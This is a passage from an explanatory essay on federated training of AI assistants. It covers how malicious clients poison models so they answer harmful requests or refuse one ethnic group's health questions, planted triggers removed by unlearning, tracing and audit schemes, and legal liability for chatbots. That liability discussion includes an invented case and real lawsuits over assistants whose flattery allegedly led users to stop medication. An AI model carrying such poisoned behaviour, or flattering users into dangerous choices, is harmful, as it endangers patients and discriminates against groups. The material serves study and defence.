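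The researchers then tried six established defences, which mostly discount updates that look unusual. The best of them raised one figure from 26% to 28% and the other from 11% to 17%. The harmful updates didn't stand out, because teaching a model to answer harmful requests and teaching it to answer ordinary ones both teach it to answer directly and in detail. In one test, a defence gave no weight to two honest clients.

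Repairing the model afterwards worked far better. Once the last round was over, the server trained the combined model on 1,000 examples written by another language model, including refusals of harmful requests. The share of safe replies rose to 84% and 83%, higher than with no attack. This repair is compatible with secure aggregation because the server never looks at an individual update, but for the same reason it doesn't reveal who did the damage. It also lets the coordinator make the final decision about what counts as safe.

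*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) gives more reason to think that malicious clients can be caught during training. It reports that safety drops markedly when a fifth of clients are malicious, but that their updates form a recognisable pattern in the small add-on that clients train, so a filter can remove them before the server combines the rest. The two studies differ on how easy harmful updates are to detect, but either way, this kind of filter has to inspect each client's update.

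Bias can be harder to notice than harmful compliance. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that tampered training data can teach a model to refuse ordinary questions connected with a chosen group but otherwise behave normally. In the paper's federated experiments, a single malicious client was enough, and defences meant to detect odd updates missed it. In another test, tampering with 1% of the training data made a medical chatbot refuse health questions from one ethnic group, creating a gap of 23 percentage points between groups. Filters on the model's output don't catch this, because a polite refusal contains nothing harmful. A patient who received one would probably think the model was being too cautious.

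These experiments involve far fewer clients than a consumer system. To match a proportion of three saboteurs in ten, an attacker would need about 2,000 phones, real or fake, in a typical Gboard round, and Google caps what each phone can contribute. A consortium of ten hospitals is much more exposed, because three malicious members would be enough to reach that proportion.

### Harm without a saboteur

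People's phones hold angry messages, insecure code and jokes that no company would knowingly train on. A company that gathers data centrally can clean it first, but in federated learning the company never sees the data. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, simulated federated training on such data with ten clients and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. When 40% of the training data was harmful, the model complied with 30.8% of harmful requests, up from 10.8%.

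Their remedy is a small filter on each phone. Deleting whatever the filter flagged brought the figure down only to 25.6%. Keeping each flagged request, pairing it with a refusal and training the model to prefer the refusal brought it down to 14.0%. The model did not become noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless requests, but its score on a test of truthfulness, which had fallen from 46.9% to 33.9%, recovered only to 38.9%.

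The experiment probably overstates the accidental risk, because forty per cent is a lot and the researchers made the harmful data partly by reversing the labels in a safety dataset, which is closer to sabotage than to an ordinary person's messages. Still, the problem is real, and the remedy, a filter, moves a decision about values onto the phone. The server trains the filter to imitate a larger safety model. The filter judges only the request, so if it flags a user's question, her phone trains the model to prefer a refusal to the answer she liked, however careful that answer was. Few people would object to this when the question is how to hurt someone, but they might when it is a frank question about drugs or politics. Without a record on the phone, neither the user nor an investigator would know that it had happened.

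### Tracing a broken rule

Two systems from 2026 are designed to identify people who break the rules without exposing everyone else. One, *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026), is for a publisher that licenses documents and suspects some institutions of using them in federated training without permission. The publisher marks the documents beforehand, for instance by having a language model rephrase them with a slight, secret bias towards certain words. A model trained on the documents picks up the bias, so the publisher can test the finished model to find out whether someone used them. FedAttr is meant to show which institutions did.

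1. In each round the coordinator requests secure sums for random groups of clients, some with the suspect and some without, and subtracts the averages. Suppose two groups that include Ana total 36 and 33, and two groups without her, each one member smaller, total 31 and 30. The estimate of her update is then 34.5 − 30.5 = 4.
2. The coordinator sends the estimate to the publisher, who adds it to the current model and measures how much stronger the mark becomes. The publisher has to look at the change because the shared model already carries the mark from earlier rounds. A test that ignored this flagged at least 57% of innocent clients, even with full access to their updates.
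3. The publisher combines the scores z from T rounds into Z = (z₁ + … + z_T)/√T and accuses the client if Z reaches 4. An innocent client's scores stay close to zero and largely cancel out. A guilty client's scores add up, so Z grows roughly in proportion to √T.

With ten clients, three of which caused the bad behavior, the procedure needed only five rounds to identify all three without wrongly flagging any others. It added 6.3% to the training time and was just as accurate with 100 clients.

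This accuracy requires giving up some privacy. Other people's contributions don't quite cancel, because the groups differ, and only the leftover noise hides Ana's update. If the coordinator requests more sums, the accusation becomes more reliable, but the estimate of her update also becomes more exact. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much leaks in each round, but the proof assumes that clients' data are alike. The system must also let the coordinator request many overlapping sums (500 in the main experiment), which a cautious designer might forbid.

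FedAttr assumes that clients follow the training protocol, so it may catch a licensee who is careless but miss one who is determined to cheat. It also does worse when clients' data differ sharply. In one such test it identified only 67% of the guilty clients, and in a more extreme one it wrongly flagged 11% of the innocent ones. Alignment data from people who disagree could well be that varied.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) deals with anonymous participants. If a server rejects five faulty updates, it can't tell whether five people made one mistake each or one person made five. VeilFL first links faults from the same participant and only later allows anyone to learn that participant's name.

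1. A participant enrols with an issuer, which checks her identity and gives her an anonymous credential tied to a secret number u that only she knows.
2. In each round she splits her update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two independent servers. Together the servers can check that the update is within a size limit, though neither sees the update itself. She also sends a pseudonym that changes every round and an encrypted tag.
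3. If her update is too large, or she submits twice in one round, the servers record a fault in a public log.
4. A tracing committee decrypts the tag on the faulty submission, which reveals U = g^u. This value is the same for all her faults, so the log can count them, but it doesn't reveal her name.
5. Once she reaches a set number of faults, a separate identification committee computes J = U^κ, where κ is a secret split among the committee's members. The issuer's directory lists participants by J, so the issuer can now look up her name.

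The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly compute u from U, or compute J from U without the help of enough members of the second committee. Waiting for repeated faults makes sense because an honest client may exceed the size limit by accident. Participants who commit no faults stay anonymous. The added cryptography takes a few milliseconds per submission, but the researchers timed only these operations and didn't train a model.

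Mishra and colleagues state that VeilFL doesn't protect against dishonest or colluding servers, a dishonest issuer or log, people who register several times, or harmful updates that stay within the size limit. The last gap is the most serious for alignment. Al Mamun and colleagues found that relatively small changes to a model's parameters can make it refuse requests, so an update that biases the model against a group might pass the size check every time. The design also needs two servers under independent control, whereas Google and Apple each run their own systems.

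### When nobody broke a rule

Some of the worst faults in a model's values could arise without any misconduct. Suppose an assistant starts flattering users because hundreds of thousands of them compared responses honestly, as the coordinator asked, and chose the ones that praised them. If the coordinator also used differential privacy, which limits how much any single user can affect the model, then a search for the responsible user must fail to the extent that this limit holds.

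An investigator would do better to look at the decisions made by the coordinator and the developer. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, averaging by device trained the model to give response X, which the smallest group strongly disliked. She could read every rating and find only sincere opinions. But if she recalculated the result with equal weight for each group, she would get Y, showing that the choice of rule produced X. Whoever chose the rule can explain why. The same approach works for the base model, the safety training and the decision to count a click as approval, provided that someone kept a record.

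Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues at IBM and the German research institute fortiss designed such a record in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022). A project owner specifies the model, the settings, how the server combines updates and any conditions the training must meet. The server and the participants then log the settings they actually used. Each entry identifies who made it, and the log exposes later tampering. Software checks the entries against the owner's conditions, for instance that every participant's reply counted equally, and an auditor receives a summary of any steps that departed from the plan. The paper's example is a group of cities that train a model to sort residents' suggestions.

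An auditor could use a log like this to determine whether the coordinator used the rule it announced, but not whether the rule was a good one, because the project owner writes the conditions. Repeating a whole training run on phones to test a different rule would also be difficult, since many users will have deleted their data or changed devices. An auditor could more realistically rerun the final stages from saved versions of the model and saved scores for each group. Google's public log of data-processing programs is a partial step toward such audits, though outsiders still can't see how the proprietary steps affect the model.

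### Can a contributor withdraw after training?

Someone who learns she helped train a model she objects to may want to withdraw her contribution. She can easily stop contributing, but removing her past contributions is hard because each round of training builds on the one before. If Ana's phone takes part in round 3, her update changes the model that everyone receives in round 4, and all later updates build on that model. Subtracting her update at the end would not undo its effect on the later ones. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) describes clients' updates as intertwined for this reason.

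*Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) observes that the most obvious solution is to retrain from scratch without the data in question. With phones, that could mean repeating weeks of training on millions of other people's devices whenever somebody leaves. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, which they call unlearning. In some methods, the server stores clients' past updates and uses them to correct the model, which secure aggregation would prevent. In others, the departing client trains the model in reverse for a while, so that it gets worse on her data. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that a server without access to the data has to rely on indirect signals, and that the forgetting may be incomplete.

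Unlearning has worked in small tests. For *HermesHFL* (2026), researchers planted a trigger in one participant's 200 training examples so that the model would give a fixed wrong answer when the trigger appeared. When the server ignored the participant's request to withdraw, the trigger still worked at least 90% of the time. After unlearning, it worked at most 0.3% of the time, the same as after full retraining.

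*FIRM* (2026), published in October, presents a forgetting method for language models that needs only one round. On two of three benchmarks, it kept more of the model's usefulness than other methods did for a similar amount of forgetting. Results on the third were mixed. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters. It is still unclear how well the method withstands manipulated contributions and clients that drop out. Manipulation is a particular worry because a request to forget also changes the model, so a saboteur could disguise a harmful change as such a request.

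The departing contributor also needs a way to check that the coordinator did what she asked. *PrivEraserVerify* and *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* propose methods that let participants do this themselves.

Even perfect, verified unlearning would give an individual little influence over a model's values. If Ana and a million other people like short replies, the model will still give short replies after she leaves. A large group that shared a view and left together could have more influence, but tests so far have measured whether models lose planted triggers or knowledge, which are much easier to check than values.

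Another option is to keep contributions separate from the beginning. In *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model from removable modules. Each data owner freezes a copy of a public model and trains an additional module beside it on their own data. A component called a router selects which modules handle each piece of text, using a separate list of numbers for each module. Because every module is trained to work with the same public model, the developer can combine them without pooling the data. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and its list of numbers. An optional last step tunes the router for all modules together, which would presumably leave a slight trace of the owner's data after the deletion.

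The test model combined a public module with seven others trained on material such as news, code and Reddit posts. It scored an average of 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected its performance on unrelated tasks. The modules leak a little of their training data. The researchers recovered 0.7% of a sample of mathematical documents from the combined model, and 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them.

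FlexOlmo is promising for alignment data but untested on it. Each module trained on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far more than any individual's ratings contain. A hospital network or a large cooperative might be able to fill a module, but if a member left, the others would have to retrain the module or try to remove the influence of her data. The router also tends to choose modules by subject, whereas someone who wants a frank assistant usually wants it to be frank about everything. An owner who withdraws depends on whoever runs the model to delete the module. Ai2 put FlexOlmo's weights online for anyone to download, and an owner who withdrew from a model released that way could not recall the copies.

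## Who is legally answerable for the harm?

To award compensation, a court needs to know who owed a duty to the injured person, but not whose data caused the model's bad behaviour. The law mostly assigns this duty by role: who made the product, who sold it, and who decided how to use the data. An invented case helps show how those roles apply when many people and organisations have trained a model together.

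A data cooperative is jointly owned by its 200,000 members. Their phones hold records of which AI responses they preferred. They tended to prefer responses that took their side, so an assistant trained on those preferences takes its users' side. David, who isn't a member, takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes. When he complains about bruising, the assistant says he knows his own body best and encourages him to stop taking the tablets. He stops taking them and has a stroke.

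Five parties had a hand in this:

- The developer supplied the base model.
- The coordinator ran the federated training and sells the finished assistant under its own name.
- The device maker installed the assistant on its phones before selling them.
- The cooperative recruited the members, and its directors approved the training.
- Ana is one of the members whose phones took part.

In the European Union, David's best claim would be against the coordinator, and he could probably claim against the device maker too. He would have more difficulty claiming against the developer or the cooperative, and Ana almost certainly owes him nothing. If the cooperative had run the training and released the assistant itself, it would take the coordinator's place, and David might win his case but be unable to collect the money.

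### Can bad advice make software defective?

David would rely mainly on the European Union's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until the same day to write the new rules into national law. If a state is late, David can't sue a company directly under the directive, because directives bind only states. He would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

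Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. David must prove only that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive counts software as a product. Its explanatory recital 13, which Lexaris reproduces, adds that this holds whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. But it does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. The coordinator would therefore argue that its software worked and merely gave David bad information.

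The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. David would reply that a newspaper only carries advice somebody else wrote, whereas the assistant's software produced the advice, and that a tendency to agree with users is a design feature that would show up in thousands of other conversations. His argument seems the better one, but no court has yet had to decide the point under the new directive.

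A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Asking an assistant about one's medicines is a foreseeable use. A notice that the assistant doesn't give medical advice would count in the coordinator's favour, but the coordinator can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

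The rules on later changes matter most for a model that keeps training on people's phones. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within its control. If the coordinator releases a newly tuned model every month, it is liable for the December version as well as the one David first installed. Its liability to him isn't reduced because members, or even a saboteur, contributed to the harm. David's own fault can reduce it, though, and a court might ask why he didn't ring his doctor.

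The coordinator could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. It would be weak here anyway, because developers have known for years that training on users' approval can produce flattery.

The directive provides compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. An assistant that slants its answers about politics, or refuses harmless questions from one ethnic group, may cause none of these harms. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might apply, but product liability does little about most of the disagreements over values that arise when people train a model together.

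### How would David prove it?

He has never seen the training records and couldn't interpret them without an expert. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the coordinator to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the coordinator doesn't, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The court also presumes this if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

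Secure aggregation complicates this, because the coordinator never had the individual updates and so can't disclose them. David has another option. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if he shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The coordinator may then try to rebut the presumption.

So the privacy technology doesn't block his claim, and he doesn't need to trace the harm to anyone's phone. He could request saved versions of the model and ask each one the same few hundred questions about medicines. If the tuned version encourages people to stop treatment far more often than the base model does, that is good evidence that there is a defect and that the tuning caused it. A coordinator that kept no old versions would have less to disclose, but it would also have little evidence to rebut a presumption against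 it.

David would still have to show that the advice caused the stroke. He may have already decided to stop taking the blood thinner, or he may have had the stroke anyway. The court can presume causation where the damage is typical of the defect, and a stroke after stopping a blood thinner on an assistant's advice seems to fit.

### The developer and the device maker

The base model is a component of the assistant, so its developer could be liable alongside the coordinator if the model encouraged people to stop treatment before tuning. If only the tuning produced that tendency, the developer could argue that the defect arose later or came from the design of the finished assistant.

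A developer that gives its model away might still be liable. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and commercial activity can include supplying software free of charge. A university group that published a model for research would probably be exempt, but a company that published one to attract customers to its paid services might not be. Whether or not the developer is exempt, the coordinator is liable for a defective component that it chose to build in.

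David can also claim against the device maker, because it installed the assistant on its phones, which makes the assistant a component of the phone. If he had downloaded the assistant from an app store, the store's owner would usually be liable only if it appeared to be the supplier and failed to identify a responsible business within a month of his asking. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, David could also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

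When several businesses are liable for the same damage, David can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the court awards him €600,000 against the coordinator and the device maker. He can collect all of it from the device maker, which must then try to recover a share from the coordinator. This rule helps him a lot if only one of them has enough money to pay.

### The cooperative, its directors and Ana

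The cooperative's liability depends on what it did. If it only arranged for members' preference records to be used in training, it supplied information and is probably not a manufacturer. If it trained a small add-on to the model and licensed that to the coordinator, it supplied software and could be liable for a defective component. If it tuned the whole model and offered the assistant to the public in the course of its business, even free of charge, it would be the manufacturer.

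David could also sue the cooperative for negligence under national law, for example because it approved the training after a test had shown that the assistant gave dangerous advice. He would have to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

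A cooperative is normally a legal person separate from those who run it, so winning a case against it doesn't entitle David to its directors' money. National laws differ, but directors are generally liable to outsiders only for their own wrongs, such as hiding that test result. They also owe duties to the cooperative, which could sue them for running it carelessly. Trustees of a data trust owe their beneficiaries a stricter duty of loyalty.

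Ana put nothing on the market. She said honestly which responses she liked, and nobody could expect her to foresee David's stroke. Her contribution was also one of 200,000, and if the coordinator used differential privacy, the assistant would have been almost the same without it. A member who deliberately trained the model to give dangerous advice could be liable, if anyone could identify him, but David's claim against the coordinator doesn't depend on finding that member.

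### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act gives David no right to compensation. It places duties on businesses, and regulators enforce them. It could still help him in court if a business broke a safety requirement meant to prevent injuries like his.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In this case the developer is the provider of the base model and the coordinator is the provider of the assistant. Since August 2025 providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers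 in August 2026.

Fine-tuning can make someone the provider of a new model, but the threshold is high. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose the developer trained a base model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If each of the 200,000 members contributes 100 comparisons of 1,000 tokens, training on all of them once takes about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/250 of the threshold.

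The tuning could therefore change how the assistant treats every patient who uses it without making anyone a new model provider. Product liability law has a test that suits David's purposes better. Under that test, a modification that takes little computation can still count as substantial if it changes the product's performance in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment and also creates or increases a hazard.

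The Act has much heavier rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay makes little difference to David, because a general assistant isn't a medical device unless its maker intends it for medical purposes. The coordinator therefore has a reason to describe the assistant as general, even if it knows people ask it about their medication.

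Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, argue that clients and servers naturally share legal responsibility because federated learning is cooperative. This is plausible when the clients are banks or hospitals that jointly develop a system, but much less so for Ana, who takes part as a private individual and markets nothing under her own name.

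### Who answers to the people whose data it was?

Data protection law does little for David because he was injured by advice, not by misuse of his records. It matters more to Ana and to the people whose words are stored on her phone. If she asked the assistant to help her answer a friend's message about an illness, the friend's health data may have been used in training too.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Two or more parties that decide this together are joint controllers. The coordinator and the cooperative might each say that they never saw Ana's data. The Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected that defence, though in cases unrelated to AI.

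In 2018, in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for processing data about the page's visitors. A month later, the court decided *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the closest parallel to the cooperative. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community organised and encouraged the preaching, kept records of the preachers and drew maps to divide up the areas. The court held that these facts supported treating the community as joint controller with the preachers, even if it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them.

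A cooperative that recruits members, tells them what to rate and agrees the purpose of the training with a coordinator is in much the same position. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) supports this view. IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, set binding rules for how its members recorded internet users' consent. The court held that such an association can be a joint controller without direct access to the data, if it exerts influence for its own purposes and so helps determine how and why the data is processed.

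Joint control has limits. In *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The retailer could be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook then did with it. The association in the IAB Europe case was likewise not automatically responsible for third parties' later use. By the same reasoning, the cooperative probably shares responsibility for the training rounds but not for everything the device maker later does with the assistant, because the cooperative has little say at that stage.

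A court would probably not treat Ana as a controller, at least if she contributed nothing but the ordinary contents of her phone. The Finnish preachers chose whom to write about and what to write, whereas Ana only switched on a setting and has very little influence over the purpose and method of the training. The household exemption, which takes purely personal activity out of data protection law, may not protect her. The preachers couldn't rely on it because their activity went beyond their private lives, and training a commercial assistant arguably does too. Even if the exemption covers Ana, it doesn't cover the companies that run the training.

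The European Union's 2025 briefing on federated learning doesn't settle who is legally answerable. It refers to "the controller of each of the devices", which describes a hospital with its own server much better than it describes Ana.

Responsibility for the finished model depends partly on whether it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, set out a test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if any reasonably likely method has an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about the people it was trained on, or of obtaining such data through queries. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot count as anonymous under this test.

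Suppose the cooperative's consent form was invalid, so the training was unlawful. If the model still contains personal data and the coordinator keeps using it, the authority has to decide whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, the authority should ask whether that company properly checked where the data came from. But if the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the unlawful training shouldn't affect its use.

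As a result, the better Ana's privacy protection works, the weaker her claim over the model becomes, although an authority can still penalise the coordinator for the unlawful training. A coordinator that adds enough noise could keep using a model that 200,000 people never validly agreed to train.

### The American cases

American courts are dealing with real cases like David's. Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died in 2026. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she had averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in the year before. Her parents allege that it helped her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams a day to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that they are suing OpenAI and its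 chief executive, Sam Altman, with claims that include product liability. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so there is no single answer to whether a chatbot is a product. The most informative early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, along with the company's founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She declined at that stage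 to hold that the app's output was protected speech, and she let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The distinction between design and ideas would help David. He could challenge the decision to train an assistant on approval and release it without adequate protection for patients, rather than one sentence about tablets. The parents of a 16-year-old took this approach in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that design choices, such as its flattering manner, made it dangerous. OpenAI denies causing his death and says he misused the service.

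Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen more suits filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, and they cite the models' flattery as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. Many of the private cases in California are now coordinated in one proceeding.

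An attorney general who sues over a misleading promise of safety doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product. But such a case depends on what the company told the public, so it would be less useful against a coordinator that made no such promise.

These claimants are suing companies and, in some cases, their executives. They are not suing the people whose thumbs-up ratings helped train the models, although those ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Federated training is unlikely to change this, because claimants have much more reason to sue a company, which has money and controls the release, than to sue Ana.

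### A responsible party that cannot pay

David's prospects are worse if the cooperative tuned the model and released the assistant itself. The cooperative would then be the manufacturer, and David could win his case but recover little.

Suppose each member pays €5 a year, which brings in €1 million. The cooperative spends most of it and has €400,000 in reserve. David needs lifelong care, and the court awards him €3 million. He will receive at most about 13% of it, and less if there are other creditors. The missing €2.6 million comes to only €13 per member, but he can't collect it from them because members of a limited-liability cooperative risk only what they have put in or promised to put in.

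Limited liability is reasonable because few people would join a cooperative if a stranger's stroke could cost them their savings, and because Ana had almost no influence over what happened. But it moves the loss from the members to David, who had no influence at all. A faulty model can also injure many people at once. A hundred injuries like David's would cost €300 million, or €1,500 per member, which few small organisations could raise even if all their members were willing to pay.

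David can claim against the developer of the base model if that model was defective, and against a device maker that installed the assistant on its phones. But if the defect came from the tuning and he downloaded the assistant directly from the cooperative, there may be nobody besides the cooperative to claim against. A developer could encourage this arrangement. It would supply a sound base model, let a poorly funded cooperative tune and release it, and earn money from the computing service. The cooperative would gain real control over the model's values, and the developer would avoid much of the legal risk.

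The European Union's product liability directive offers only a partial remedy. If the liable parties are insolvent, member states may, but don't have to, compensate victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money. The directive also allows a larger manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small company whose defective software it built into its product. A small cooperative that supplies an add-on could ask for such a promise. David could still sue the cooperative, but he would have little reason to, since the manufacturer would owe him the full amount.

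Insurance is the more obvious answer, and a coordinator or a regulator could require a cooperative to buy it before training starts. But it would be expensive, because insurers prefer risks that are independent of one another, and a shared model can give the same bad advice to thousands of patients in the same week. A cooperative could instead ask a wealthier company to release the model and cover any claims, but a company that has to pay for the model's mistakes will want final control over how it behaves.

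## What happens when the company that builds the model decides?

Companies already have the final say over nearly all widely used assistants. They write the rules for how their models should behave, decide which user signals count in training, and get permission to use people's data through settings and terms of service.

OpenAI (2024) based the first draft of its rules, the Model Spec, on its existing documentation, its research and its experience in designing model behaviour. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and its staff wrote the new one published in January 2026 with comments from outside experts. Apple has published much less. In a June 2026 account of its models, Apple listed four general principles, one of which is to represent users around the world authentically. It said its own graders score responses on qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions, but it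 didn't explain what graders should do when these qualities conflict.

Companies sometimes keep the detailed rules private. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta standards document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

Publishing the rules gives outsiders something concrete to question, as OpenAI points out about its Model Spec. But a company can publish sensible rules and still train its model on signals that conflict with them, as OpenAI did in 2025.

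### What users agree to

Furno (2026) observes in *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l'entraînement de ses IA* that AI companies commonly train on people's conversations with chatbots. Their terms differ mainly in what happens to a user who does nothing. The table covers personal accounts, with Apple's terms as of autumn 2026 and the other companies' as of the end of 2025.

| Company | Default | How to refuse | How long the company keeps the data |
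|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Trains on conversations | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini) | Uses adults' conversations to improve its services | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Asks users to choose, with the switch preset to "on" | Turn the switch off | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise normally 30 days |
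| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains on conversations and on adults' public posts | File an objection in the EU; no general opt-out in the US | Decided case by case |
| Apple (Siri) | Doesn't train foundation models on users' interactions | Choose "Not Now" at setup | Up to two years if the user opts in; longer for interactions that reviewers have checked |

The default matters a great deal because many people never open the settings. If one user in ten changes the setting, a company that trains unless people object gets data from 90% of its users, while a company that asks permission first gets it from 10%. That 10% may also differ from other users, perhaps by being keener on technology, so asking first, though more respectful, can produce a less representative model.

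OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't train on business customers' data by default. A law firm therefore gets this protection automatically, but its lawyers have to turn it on in the settings when they use the same assistant at home.

For alignment, the terms on ratings matter most. When a user of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company receives the whole conversation and may train on it, even if the user has switched training off. Many people who click probably don't know they are giving this permission.

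None of these settings lets a user choose what her data is used to train the model to do. She might be happy to help it write better French but object to making it more sycophantic, and the same switch controls both.

### Apple's change of policy

For years Apple was the exception among these companies. In its summary of training data for January 2026, Apple (2026) still promised not to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence, on people's private data or interactions. At a press event on 8 June, its software chief, Craig Federighi, presented a new system built partly with Google's technology and said that users' requests are "never stored". Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported the remark.

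According to the German article *Siri AI und KI-Training*, Apple changed the wording of its promise after the end of August so that it no longer covers users who explicitly choose to help improve the models. On 14 September Apple released iOS 27, which asks people who turn on the new Siri to choose between "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) attributes the change to Apple's need for customer data to make the assistant work well.

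*Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller, who points out that people who opt in share the same kinds of data as before. Apple already collected their recordings and transcripts from Siri, Dictation and Translate, and now it also uses them to train its foundation models.

Even before iOS 27, Apple's old promise about foundation models did not cover the models it fine-tuned for Siri. Apple explained in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, that it could keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years and use them to fine-tune Siri, even if the user had not opted in. Opting in mainly added audio recordings to what Apple could keep and use.

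An opt-in is still better than what most of Apple's rivals offer, but several details weaken it:

- The button that gives consent is blue and prominent, while the one that refuses is grey. *Siri AI und KI-Training* also notes that "Not Now" suggests the phone will ask again.
- On the day iOS 27 came out, Furno found the new exception on Apple's American privacy page, but the French page still carried the old promise.
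- Six weeks later, Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* still described the purpose as improving Siri, Dictation and "limited other language processing features", without mentioning foundation models. It may describe only the older version of the setting, but someone who looked there for an explanation would miss the most important new use.
- Reviewers who check a request may see related details, such as the names of the user's contacts. Those contacts have agreed to nothing.
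- The choice a person makes on her iPhone carries over to other Siri devices she sets up with it. If one is a speaker in the kitchen, her family and guests may be contributing too.

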